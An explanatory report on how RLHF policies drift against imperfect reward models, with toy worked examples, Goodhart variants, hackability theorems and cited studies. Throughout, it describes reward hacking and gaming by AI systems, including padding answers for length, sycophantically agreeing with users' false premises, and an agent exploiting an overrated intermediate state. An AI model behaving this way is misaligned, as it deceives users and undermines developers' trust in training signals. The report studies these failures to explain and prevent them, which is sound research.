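# Distortion equilibrium: where a reward model and the policy optimised against it settle

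## What it means for a reward model and a policy to settle

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant method for getting a language model to behave as its developers want. Because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, the developers ask people to compare answers, train a reward model to predict those comparisons, and then train the language model (the policy) to earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model gets some things wrong, and a policy trained hard enough against it will drift towards whatever it overrates. A "distortion equilibrium" is the state in which that drift stops. The policy's behaviour and score have then both settled away from where the developers wanted them, often in a predictable direction.

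The intended objective, written u, is what the designers want from an output. Because u is not observable during training, the only available signal is the learned reward, r, which is the score the reward model gives an output. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. The reference policy is the same model before any reward optimisation.

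### From comparisons to a policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. Their procedure is essentially still the standard one, which Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The OpenAI team drew pairs of summaries of the same post, some of them from the current policy, and paid labellers to pick the better of each pair. They released about 65,000 of these choices. The choices are already only a proxy for u. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

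Next the team fitted a reward model. The usual assumption, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952, ties the chance that a person prefers output A to output B to the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The probability that a person chooses one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give even odds, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting r to make the choices people made as probable as possible, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change the fit.

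Then comes the reinforcement learning. The policy generates summaries, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. It tries to maximise

expected r − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the policy's outputs. It is zero if the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger β means weaker optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to the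 text the reward model was trained on.

Suppose a summariser can write only three summaries of a post: a muddled one, a concise one, and a padded one that repeats itself. The reward model scores the muddled and concise summaries correctly, but it gives credit for length, so it scores the padded summary 3 instead of the 0.5 it deserves.

| Summary | u | r | Reference policy | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.2 |
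|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 0 | 0 | 50% | 10% | about 0% |
| Concise | 2 | 2 | 45% | 69% | 6% |
| Padded | 0.5 | 3 | 5% | 21% | 94% |
| Average r | | | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.94 |
| Average u | | | 0.93 | 1.48 | 0.59 |

The trained columns are calculated by multiplying each summary's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the three add up to one. This is the exact solution of the maximisation problem, which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls an "exponential tilt" of the reference policy. At β = 1, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.43, and both averages have gone up. At β = 0.2, the divergence is 2.65 and the learned reward is higher still, but the summaries are worse than before training.

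The length bias occurs in real reward models. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that average answers on one question-answering task grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) over training, and attributed all but 2% of the gain in reward to the shift to longer answers. Longer answers can be better, but r is in error because it rises more with length than u does.

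### Error in the score, distortion in the behaviour

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, distinguishes errors in the score from errors in the behaviour. It defines a "proxy gap" as the difference between the true objective and the proxy on a particular output, and uses the term hacking only when optimisation moves probability towards outputs that score well but are in fact worse. Distortion is likewise a property of the behaviour, the systematic difference between what a policy does after training on r and what it would do after training on u.

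In the toy case, the reward model overrates the padded summary by 2.5 points whatever β is, but the distortion varies enormously with β. At β = 1, the actual policy writes the padded summary 21% of the time, while a policy trained on u would write it 2% of the time. At β = 0.2, the figures are 94% and practically zero. A routine test of the reward model would not have caused much concern, because r correctly ranks about 92% of pairs of differing summaries drawn from the reference policy, which rarely writes padded ones. Large errors can also be harmless. Adding 2.5 points to all three correct scores does not change the policy.

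This is why some recent theory measures the damage by what the policy achieves. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* evaluates a fitted reward by the true reward of the policy it induces, not just by its prediction error on the reference policy's outputs. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) measures the performance gap between a model optimally aligned to the true ("gold") reward and one optimally aligned to the proxy. For the toy summariser, that gap is 0.23 at β = 1 and 1.41 at β = 0.2.

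Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, may well arise in the same way. If raters favour answers that accept a false premise, the reward model can learn the heuristic that agreement is good. Optimisation can then amplify the bias in the ratings into a pronounced habit in the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops this account.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, which is popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" and usually attributed to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant later distinguished four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The toy summariser is an example of the extremal variant, because r tracks u well over ordinary outputs (the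 correlation under the reference policy is 0.86) but fails at the top of the scale, where optimisation pushes the policy. Stiennon and colleagues saw much the same pattern with real labellers. Light optimisation improved the summaries, heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to people's preferences.

In machine learning, reward hacking means optimising an imperfect proxy and getting poor results by the true standard, though how poor is disputed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition: a proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. They illustrate it with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Rewarding the robot for only the attic and bedroom is not hackable,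 because no plan with a higher proxy reward has a lower true reward. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. The definition is so strict that, once all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

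Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a usable definition of hacking should exclude rewards nobody would have considered proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. They also want a threshold, since mediocre results are not obviously hacking. Under their definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on a starting policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than that policy did. By this standard the toy summariser hacks its reward at β = 0.2 (a true reward of 0.59, against 0.93 for the starting policy) but not at β = 1, although its behaviour is distorted in both cases.

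Distortion is the broader notion, and it includes runs that a threshold would miss. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal-reasoning experiment in which the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over roughly 15,000 reward calls while the true reward fluctuated around zero throughout. The true reward did not collapse, but the training achieved almost nothing that its designers wanted.

### Three resting points

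Where the process comes to rest depends on who is still adapting to whom.

If the developers fit r once and then freeze it, only the policy adapts. With β above zero there is exactly one best policy, the exponential tilt, and training moves the policy towards it. This is the frozen-reward optimum, and the trained columns of the table are two examples. Calling it an equilibrium is a loose use of the word, since only one side is making a choice. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that an agent in a game may treat the other players as part of its environment when they are frozen, but not when everyone is changing at once. A frozen reward model is therefore part of the policy's environment.

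Developers can also repeat the process. Stiennon and colleagues described their steps as repeatable, with new comparisons drawn partly from the latest policy. The reward model and the policy then depend on each other. They are at a retraining fixed point when refitting the reward model on the policy's outputs, and then reoptimising the policy, changes neither. Each is a best response to the other as it currently stands, without accounting for how the other would change in response. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium.

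A reward model and a policy can settle in this way and still be wrong. In the padded summaries example, suppose that the labellers themselves are misled by length and choose padded over concise 73% of the time, as the scores 3 and 2 imply. With enough fresh comparisons, refitting gives back the same r, and the distorted policy doesn't change. But if the labellers dislike padding and the reward model had merely seen too few padded summaries, refitting on the new comparisons will lower the padded score, and the policy will change. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) makes the general point in a related setting, where an agent refits its model of the world to data that its own actions produced. Under a smoothness assumption a fixed point exists, but retraining isn't guaranteed to reach it, and it isn't guaranteed to have the desired properties. For language models,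 *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies the loop experimentally, comparing the reward model from each round with a gold standard.

The remaining possibility is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which a leader moves first and takes into account the follower's best response. Gauthier and colleagues make the policy the leader, so its optimisation accounts for how retraining on its outputs will change the reward model. The reward model, as follower, is fitted to whatever data results. Other researchers make the reward model the leader. Unlike a policy at a retraining fixed point, a policy that leads may avoid outputs that score well under the current reward model. For example, padded summaries may earn a high reward only until the labellers' verdicts come back, so a policy optimised with this in mind could do better by not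 producing them.

The retraining fixed point and the Stackelberg equilibrium are equilibria between a reward model and a policy that both adapt, whereas the frozen-reward optimum is the policy's optimum against a fixed reward model.

### The status of the term

"Distortion equilibrium" is not an established technical term, and no paper appears to define it. Wang and Huang (2026) come closest in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They call reward hacking a "structural equilibrium" and define a distortion index, the weight an agent gives a quality divided by the weight its designers give it. But their proofs hold the evaluation system fixed, as they note, so their equilibrium is only the agent's optimum against a frozen reward. Research in which both sides adapt uses other terms. Some of it studies Stackelberg games, and some studies "performative stability", the property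 of a model that remains the best fit to the data its own deployment generates. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) is a recent example of work on performative stability.

"Distortion" already has another meaning in RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) borrows the term from voting theory and defines it as the best average utility that any permitted policy could give a population of users, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over populations. A perfect method scores 1. The loss arises because users disagree and their pairwise choices carry too little information to recover what would serve them best on average. The toy summariser at β = 0.2 would score about 3.4 on the same kind of ratio, though for a single case rather than the worst one. The term is still used this way, as in *Distortion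 of AI Alignment Revisited*, but these ratios can't be converted to distortion in this report's sense, because a ratio of 3 gives the size of the utility loss and not the direction in which behaviour has moved.

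## Where the errors in a learned reward come from

The learned reward is r = u + error. Only errors that differ between answers to the same prompt matter, such as the 2.5 points by which the toy reward model overrates padded summaries.

The gap between u and r builds up in stages. Raters' standards differ slightly from the developers'. Training combines many raters' choices into one score, even though the raters disagree. The reward model may lack the information or capacity to represent even that combined score. It learns from a limited number of comparisons, so its scores contain sampling noise. It also has to extrapolate when it scores outputs unlike any in its training data.

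| Source of error | Do more comparisons of the same kind remove it? | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' biases | No | Agreement, confidence and anything else that sways raters |
| Merging raters who disagree | No | What most people mildly prefer, over what a few badly need |
| Qualities the reward model can't represent | No, that takes a different model or more information | Visible traits that usually accompany the hidden quality |
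| Limited data | Yes | Nothing in particular |
| Extrapolation | Only if they cover the new outputs | Exaggerated versions of traits that scored well in training |

Sampling noise is the only error that ordinary data collection fixes. If 100 people compare two equally good answers, the estimated difference in score has a standard error of 0.2, and with 10,000 people it falls to 0.02. The noise isn't systematically biased towards any behaviour, but a policy that searches for high scores will tend to find answers that were overrated by chance. A larger dataset doesn't remove the other errors and only reproduces them more accurately.

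### Sycophancy

When a user's prompt contains a false belief, some possible answers agree with it and others correct it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers determine which kind gets the higher average score. Each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer has some log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average of these log-odds over pairs is positive. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any score, so the error can arise even when the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly.

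Counting wins isn't enough to predict whether the learned reward favours agreement or correction, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose nine corrections in ten are curt, and raters choose agreement over them 55% of the time, while the tenth is so good that they choose agreement only 5% of the time. Raters are more likely to choose agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but the average log-odds of choosing it is −0.11, so the learned reward favours correction on average.

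Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreeing seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, this bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but that is still a conjecture.

To measure how common the bias is, the same paper added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to endorse the mistake and 64 under instructions to correct it, and public reward models scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average score. Picking the best-scoring of several sampled answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

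Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a stricter test on five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion, so an inability to identify the right answer can't explain the later errors. Then they had the user suggest a wrong answer. The best of the five, Skywork-Qwen-8B, switched to the user's answer 24% of the time. The leaderboard leader switched 31% of the time, a model from AllenAI 58%, and an older model built on DeBERTa 63%.

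Reward models also overrate confident wording. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of doubt. When the hedge was on the correct answer instead, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to judgements that Google's Gemma made using Anthropic's constitution for Claude as a guide. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted model gave it a positive weight. The model scores answers on a rubric of named behaviours, so the researchers could see this weight and could refit the model with a rule against positive weights on undesirable behaviours. An ordinary reward model has no weights on named behaviours to inspect or constrain.

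### Length

Length is harder to judge because longer answers are often better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which scores rose with length when the added text carried information, and levelled off beyond roughly 100 tokens. A correlation between reward and length therefore doesn't prove an error. A test for one has to vary length while holding quality fixed.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias using school mathematics problems. For each problem they generated a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words), and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

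The DeBERTa model had the usual bias towards longer answers. It did no better than chance when the two answers were of similar length, but usually scored the correct answer higher once that answer had been padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. A policy trained against one of these models could drift towards terse answers at the expense of correctness. The direction of a distortion therefore varies between reward models, and predicting it requires measuring the particular model in use.

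Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the overcorrected models, still had a correlation of 0.27 between reward and length on a broad benchmark. An auditor who looked only at that correlation would have concluded that the model favoured long answers.

The length error, at least, is fairly easy to repair. Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's internal activations over padded correct answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as the "length direction". They then subtracted the activations' component in that direction before the model computed its score. In the DeBERTa model, this reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. But average accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, when the five repaired models each picked the best of 64 answers to a mathematics problem.

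The same intervention failed on sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or doing other damage. This makes sense, because agreeing with a correct user is good, and the reward model seems to encode both kinds of agreement together. Even a successful correction may not be enough, since *Reward Bias Substitution* finds that correcting one bias redirects the optimisation towards others.

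### Hidden qualities and unfamiliar outputs

Wang and colleagues describe a reward model as a lossy compression of what people value, which can give quite different behaviours the same score. Their example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that looks like one.

Under the exponential tilt, two outputs with the same score keep the ratio they had in the reference policy, so giving real and fake proofs equal scores doesn't by itself push the policy towards fabrication. (This changes if a real proof takes effort to produce, as a later section explains.) The push comes from the features the reward model can detect. Suppose raters check answers for accuracy, the reward model can count citations but can't detect accuracy, and accurate answers usually contain more citations. The fitted model will credit citations with the effect of accuracy, and the policy will learn to add citations. Statisticians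 call this error in the weight omitted-variable bias, and a larger sample only estimates the wrong weight more precisely.

Leaving information out of a reward model's rubric can also protect against bias. *From Constitutions to Control* points out that the model then has less capacity to learn a bias that depends on that information.

Extrapolation errors come from regularities that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) created such a regularity by adding the words "Yes, you are right." to a share of the training responses, for example 40%. It then tested on pairs in which the worse answer began with the same words, and a standard Bradley–Terry reward model proved vulnerable to this.

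Accidental regularities are probably widespread in learned rewards. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored text partly by how much it resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation between score and resemblance averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. The most likely explanation is that these language models wrote many of the answers in the training data. New comparisons would help only if they included both good and bad answers in unfamiliar styles.

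### Raters who disagree

So far u has represented a single standard. If users want different things, the developers might reasonably aim for the highest average utility. They can fail even with honest raters and unlimited comparisons, and "distortion" in the social-choice sense measures how badly.

In Gölz and colleagues' model, each user has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and chooses between two outputs by a Bradley–Terry formula that multiplies the difference in utility by a constant s. The larger s is, the more reliably people choose the output they like better. If people have a 99% chance of picking the best possible output over the worst, s is about 4.6.

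In a two-group example at that value, answer A to a medical question includes a warning about a drug interaction, and answer B leaves it out. For the 18% of users who take the other drug, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. For the remaining 82%, the warning is clutter, so A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.1. The first group chooses A 99% of the time, and the second chooses B 61% of the time. Overall, B wins 50.4% of comparisons.

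A reward model fitted to these choices scores B about 0.02 higher than A, and a policy optimised hard enough against it writes B. But the average utility of A is 0.18 and that of B is 0.082, so the policy gets less than half of the achievable utility. On the reward model's scale, A should have scored 0.45 higher than B. The model ranks them wrongly because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but carries little information about how strongly they prefer it. The few people who need the warning almost always choose A, but this doesn't outweigh the slight preference for B among the many who don't need it.

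Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that, when each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

This is 2.34 at s = 4.6, and close to s/2 when s is large. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves exactly this guarantee. It looks for a policy whose outputs win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy within the permitted KL divergence from the reference, instead of fitting scores. NLHF doesn't preserve the drug warning, since B wins the majority, but the guarantee still holds.

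RLHF has weaker guarantees. With no limit on how far the policy may move, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the same expression (5.5 at s = 4.6), and its worst case is at least about s when s is large. With a KL limit, the worst case grows exponentially in s. If the two outputs in each comparison are drawn in a correlated way, distortion can be arbitrarily large.

The errors come from pairs of answers that raters seldom compare. For example, with s still at 4.6, 95% of users might value an expert's answer c at 1, a decent answer a at 0.22 and an odd answer b at 0, while the other 5% value b at 1 and the rest at 0. Then b beats c 5.9% of the time and a beats c 5.1% of the time, but a beats b 70% of the time. If c appears in the comparisons 100 times as often as a or b, the fitted scores mostly reflect the comparisons with c, and b scores higher than a. If the policy can also hardly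 ever write c, because the reference policy almost never does, RLHF chooses b, although the average utility of a is about four times as high. NLHF would choose a because it uses the direct comparison between a and b.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one depends on a mismatch between the outputs people compare and the outputs the policy can produce. When the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, nobody yet knows how bad RLHF's distortion can be. But more data doesn't remove the error from merging, because additional comparisons shrink the sampling terms in these bounds without changing the ratios.

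### Means treated as ends

People often choose something for what it leads to. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may order them to be healthy. A reward model that assumes people value what they choose for its own sake will reward the vegetables instead of health.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out in an environment with only three states. The agent starts in a waiting state that gives no reward, and each attempt to leave has a small probability of success. When it succeeds, the agent moves to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay put or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and then returns it to the waiting state.

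Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and each attempt to leave succeeds one time in 50. The best policy always moves on and averages 0.37 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it is +1 instead of −1 because people know this state leads somewhere good. Under the learned reward, always moving on averages 0.40 per step, while staying in the intermediate state forever averages 1. The optimised policy therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible for any policy. With these rewards, the failure occurs whenever the chance of leaving is below one in 19.

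This error can arise naturally because the usual method for learning rewards from clips of behaviour assumes that people judge a clip only by the reward earned within it, when they also care about where it ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves and take the future into account in this way, the method learns the long-run value of each state as if it were the immediate reward, even with unlimited data. In the three-state environment, optimising that learned reward produces the worst policy for almost any payoff larger than the cost.

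An environment is vulnerable when its rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can occupy some promising but unrewarding state any number of times. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which an agent with a learned reward, playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to reward a patient's brief abstentions from a compulsion. A cured patient would stop producing them, so the best policy by that reward might be to keep the patient at the stage of brief abstentions.

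Marklund and colleagues prove the disastrous outcome only for the three-state environment, and a real reward model is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. The danger also seems greater for agents that act over many steps than for a chatbot whose answer gets a single score, because the chatbot has no intermediate state to stay in.

### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines how an error affects the course of training. It covers policy gradient, the family of methods that RLHF normally uses, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest version, each output's weight changes at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average score.

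Two kinds of error are harmless under this rule. If a bad output's score is wrong but still below the policy's initial average, training makes that output less likely anyway. And if the initial policy almost never produces an output, even a badly wrong score for it hardly affects the updates.

The second kind of harmlessness, which depends on the output being rare, lasts only for a limited amount of training. In the proof, the output has to be exponentially rarer the longer training runs. At the optimum for a frozen reward, rarity may offer no protection. With β = 0.2, a lead of 3 points in score multiplies an output's odds by e^15, or about 3.3 million, so an output that began at one in a million could become most of what the policy writes.

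The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. A subtler error is giving a bad output a middling score, which can slow training through the same mechanism that makes some errors helpful.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else, and that the initial policy produces them 1%, 20% and 79% of the time. Its average reward is −0.62. Training increases an output's weight in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.20 × 1.42 for the mediocre output and 0.01 × 1.62 for the best one, so the mediocre output's weight grows more than 17 times as fast. Soon the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time. The best output's reward is then only 0.2 above the average, and the output is so improbable that training makes little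 progress towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay before the policy learns to produce the best output can be arbitrarily long if that output starts out rare enough.

If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, only the best output scores above the average, so the policy moves directly towards it and training speeds up. This can happen only if the mediocre output starts out more likely than the best one. The proof concerns how long training takes to reach the best output, which the policy would also reach eventually with correct scores.

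Partial credit can cause the same stall even without a learned reward. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model than the other, giving half a point for each could leave it following only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both could teach it to do so. When the two instructions were about equally hard, either scheme tended to work.

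For these reasons, the usual test of a reward model, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, is a doubtful guide to what training on it will achieve. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They compared ranking accuracy with a version that does not penalise mistakes about outputs scoring below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the true gains better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative.

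## How far a policy moves against a frozen reward model

How far a policy moves against a frozen reward model depends on β and on how often the reference policy already produces high-scoring outputs. Whether the move helps depends on how u varies among the outputs that training favours.

### The best policy against a fixed score

For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy writes output y. The exponential tilt used for the toy summariser is

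p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where the rescaling factor Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's outputs.

To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives r(y) = β log Z + β log[p*(y)/p₀(y)]. Substituting this into the training objective for an arbitrary policy p gives

expected r − β × KL(p ‖ p₀) = β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

β log Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest exactly when p equals p*. For the toy summariser at β = 1, Z is 4.83 and β log Z is 1.57, which matches the average learned reward of 2.00 minus the penalty of 0.43.

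Under this tilt, the lead in score that an output needs to overcome its rarity grows only logarithmically with that rarity. An output that starts a million times rarer than another becomes equally likely once its score is 13.8β higher, and one that starts a trillion times rarer needs only twice that lead. This matters a great deal when a few rare outputs have enormous scores.

### When no best policy exists

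The argument works only if Z is finite. This holds whenever there are finitely many outputs or the scores are bounded, because Z can't exceed exp(highest score / β). A language model with a limited context window can write only finitely many texts, so strictly speaking a real policy always has an optimum.

With infinitely many outputs and no upper limit on scores, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if the chance of a score above x under the reference policy is e^−x, then Z equals β/(β − 1) when β is above 1. When β is 1 or less, Z is infinite and the objective has no maximum.

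A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, Z is infinite for every β, so no optimum exists, however weak the optimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, in this case, for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy earns an average reward above that level while its KL divergence stays below that limit.

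The construction takes all outputs that score above some threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average reward. Suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. With c = 10 and t = 10,000, the construction raises the probability of such scores from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, at a KL of about 0.02. With t at a million, a probability of one in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the KL falls to about 0.0003.

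Nearly all of this policy's outputs are the same as before. If u is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly, even as the learned reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

They don't claim that training would find these policies. When the objective has no maximum, many policies score well, and the training algorithm determines which one emerges. They think the danger is greater if developers adjust β to hold the KL at a target, as some do, because the easiest way to raise the reward is then to make the rare exploits more extreme. A ceiling on the learned reward would prevent the failure, but it would misrepresent the true stakes if they are heavy-tailed, as they are for an agent that trades shares and should care about enormous losses.

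Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found one so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13 nats (units based on natural logarithms), while adding only about 0.02 to the average reward. This is reassuring about these two models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

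### Why u can rise and then fall

Light tails alone don't explain what happens to u, so we start with a well-behaved case. Suppose r = u + error, where u and the error are independent and normally distributed over the reference policy's outputs. Let u have variance 1, the error have variance 0.5, and β = 0.5.

Because exp(r/β) is the product of exp(u/β) and exp(error/β), the tilt acts on the two parts separately. Tilting a normal distribution with variance v raises its mean by v/β, leaves its variance unchanged and gives it a KL divergence of v/(2β²) nats from the original. The average of u therefore rises by 2, which adds 2 nats, and the average error rises by 1, which adds 1 nat. The developers see the learned reward rise by 3, of which 2 is real, and the policy ends up 3 nats from where it started.

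Training on u with the same β would also have raised u by 2, so the error did not reduce the gain in u. It did add 1 point of reward that reflects no gain in u, and it accounted for 1 of the 3 nats of KL. With all 3 nats used on u, u would have risen by 2.45.

Halving β doubles both gains and quadruples the KL, so u grows with the square root of the KL and the real share of the gain stays at two thirds for every β. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derived the general formula for this share, which is the variance of u divided by the variance of r. They pointed out that independent noise of this kind can't make the true objective fall, although the true objective did fall in their experiments.

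Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, obtain the matching result for best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. If u and r are jointly normal, the gain in u, in standard deviations, is the gain in r multiplied by their correlation. Again, u rises more slowly than r but never falls. Outside the normal case, the correlation predicted the gain poorly. In a programming test, a learned scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 delivered only 32% of what perfect scoring would have achieved at n = 4,096. Some language-model judges with a correlation near 0.12 delivered 74% at n = 32, because they were good at identifying the top answers even though their scores fitted poorly overall.

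The derivative of the average u under the tilted policy with respect to 1/β equals the covariance between u and r under that policy. As the developers lower β, average u therefore rises as long as u and r are positively correlated among the outputs the policy now produces. It peaks where the covariance reaches zero and falls once the covariance turns negative. In the normal example the covariance is 1 at every β, so there is no peak.

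The toy summariser's average u rises from 0.93 to a peak of 1.49 at β ≈ 0.88, then falls below its starting level once β is less than about 0.32. At β = 0.2 the policy produces almost only concise and padded summaries, which r ranks in the wrong order, so the correlation between u and r has fallen from 0.86 to nearly −1.

The error can also do damage without favouring bad outputs on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example where u is normal with variance 1. The error averages zero at every level of u, but it has variance 4 when u is within 1 of its average and is absent otherwise. If the developers keep only outputs with very high scores, nearly all of these will be middling outputs with a large positive error, because an error of that size is far more common than a u of that size. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limiting average of u. Working through the example gives 1, the top of the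 range where the error occurs, but in either case the average stays bounded however strict the selection. If the error were independent of u, the average would grow without limit.

They think the most likely reason Gao and colleagues saw a fall, even though open reward models appear to be light-tailed, is that u and the error are dependent. They do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

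### Almost every proxy is hackable

Suppose the developers reduce the padded summary's score from 3 to 1.9. The reward model now ranks all three summaries correctly, but it can still give the worse of two policies a higher average score. A policy that always writes the padded summary averages 1.9 on r and 0.5 on u, while a policy that writes the concise summary 60% of the time and the muddled one 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both.

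Skalse and colleagues find that, constant rewards aside, a proxy reward r is unhackable over all randomised policies only if it ranks those policies exactly as the true utility u does. For single answers to a prompt, r would have to equal u apart from a change of scale and zero point.

The proof is easiest if policies can be mixed by choosing one at random at the start. We assume that u and r never disagree about which of two policies is better, so some policy is best by both and another is worst by both. Mixing these two in different proportions produces every value of u and of r in between. Any other policy matches one mixture in u and one mixture in r. If those mixtures were different, a third mixture halfway between them would be better than the policy by one reward and worse by the other, which contradicts the assumption. The two mixtures are therefore the same, so u and r rank all policies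 in the same order.

The theorem covers any set of policies that has some volume, however small, so it still applies if we consider only policies that are close to the best by the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It also applies under a KL limit if the reference gives every output some probability, because the policies within a given KL distance of the reference then form such a set.

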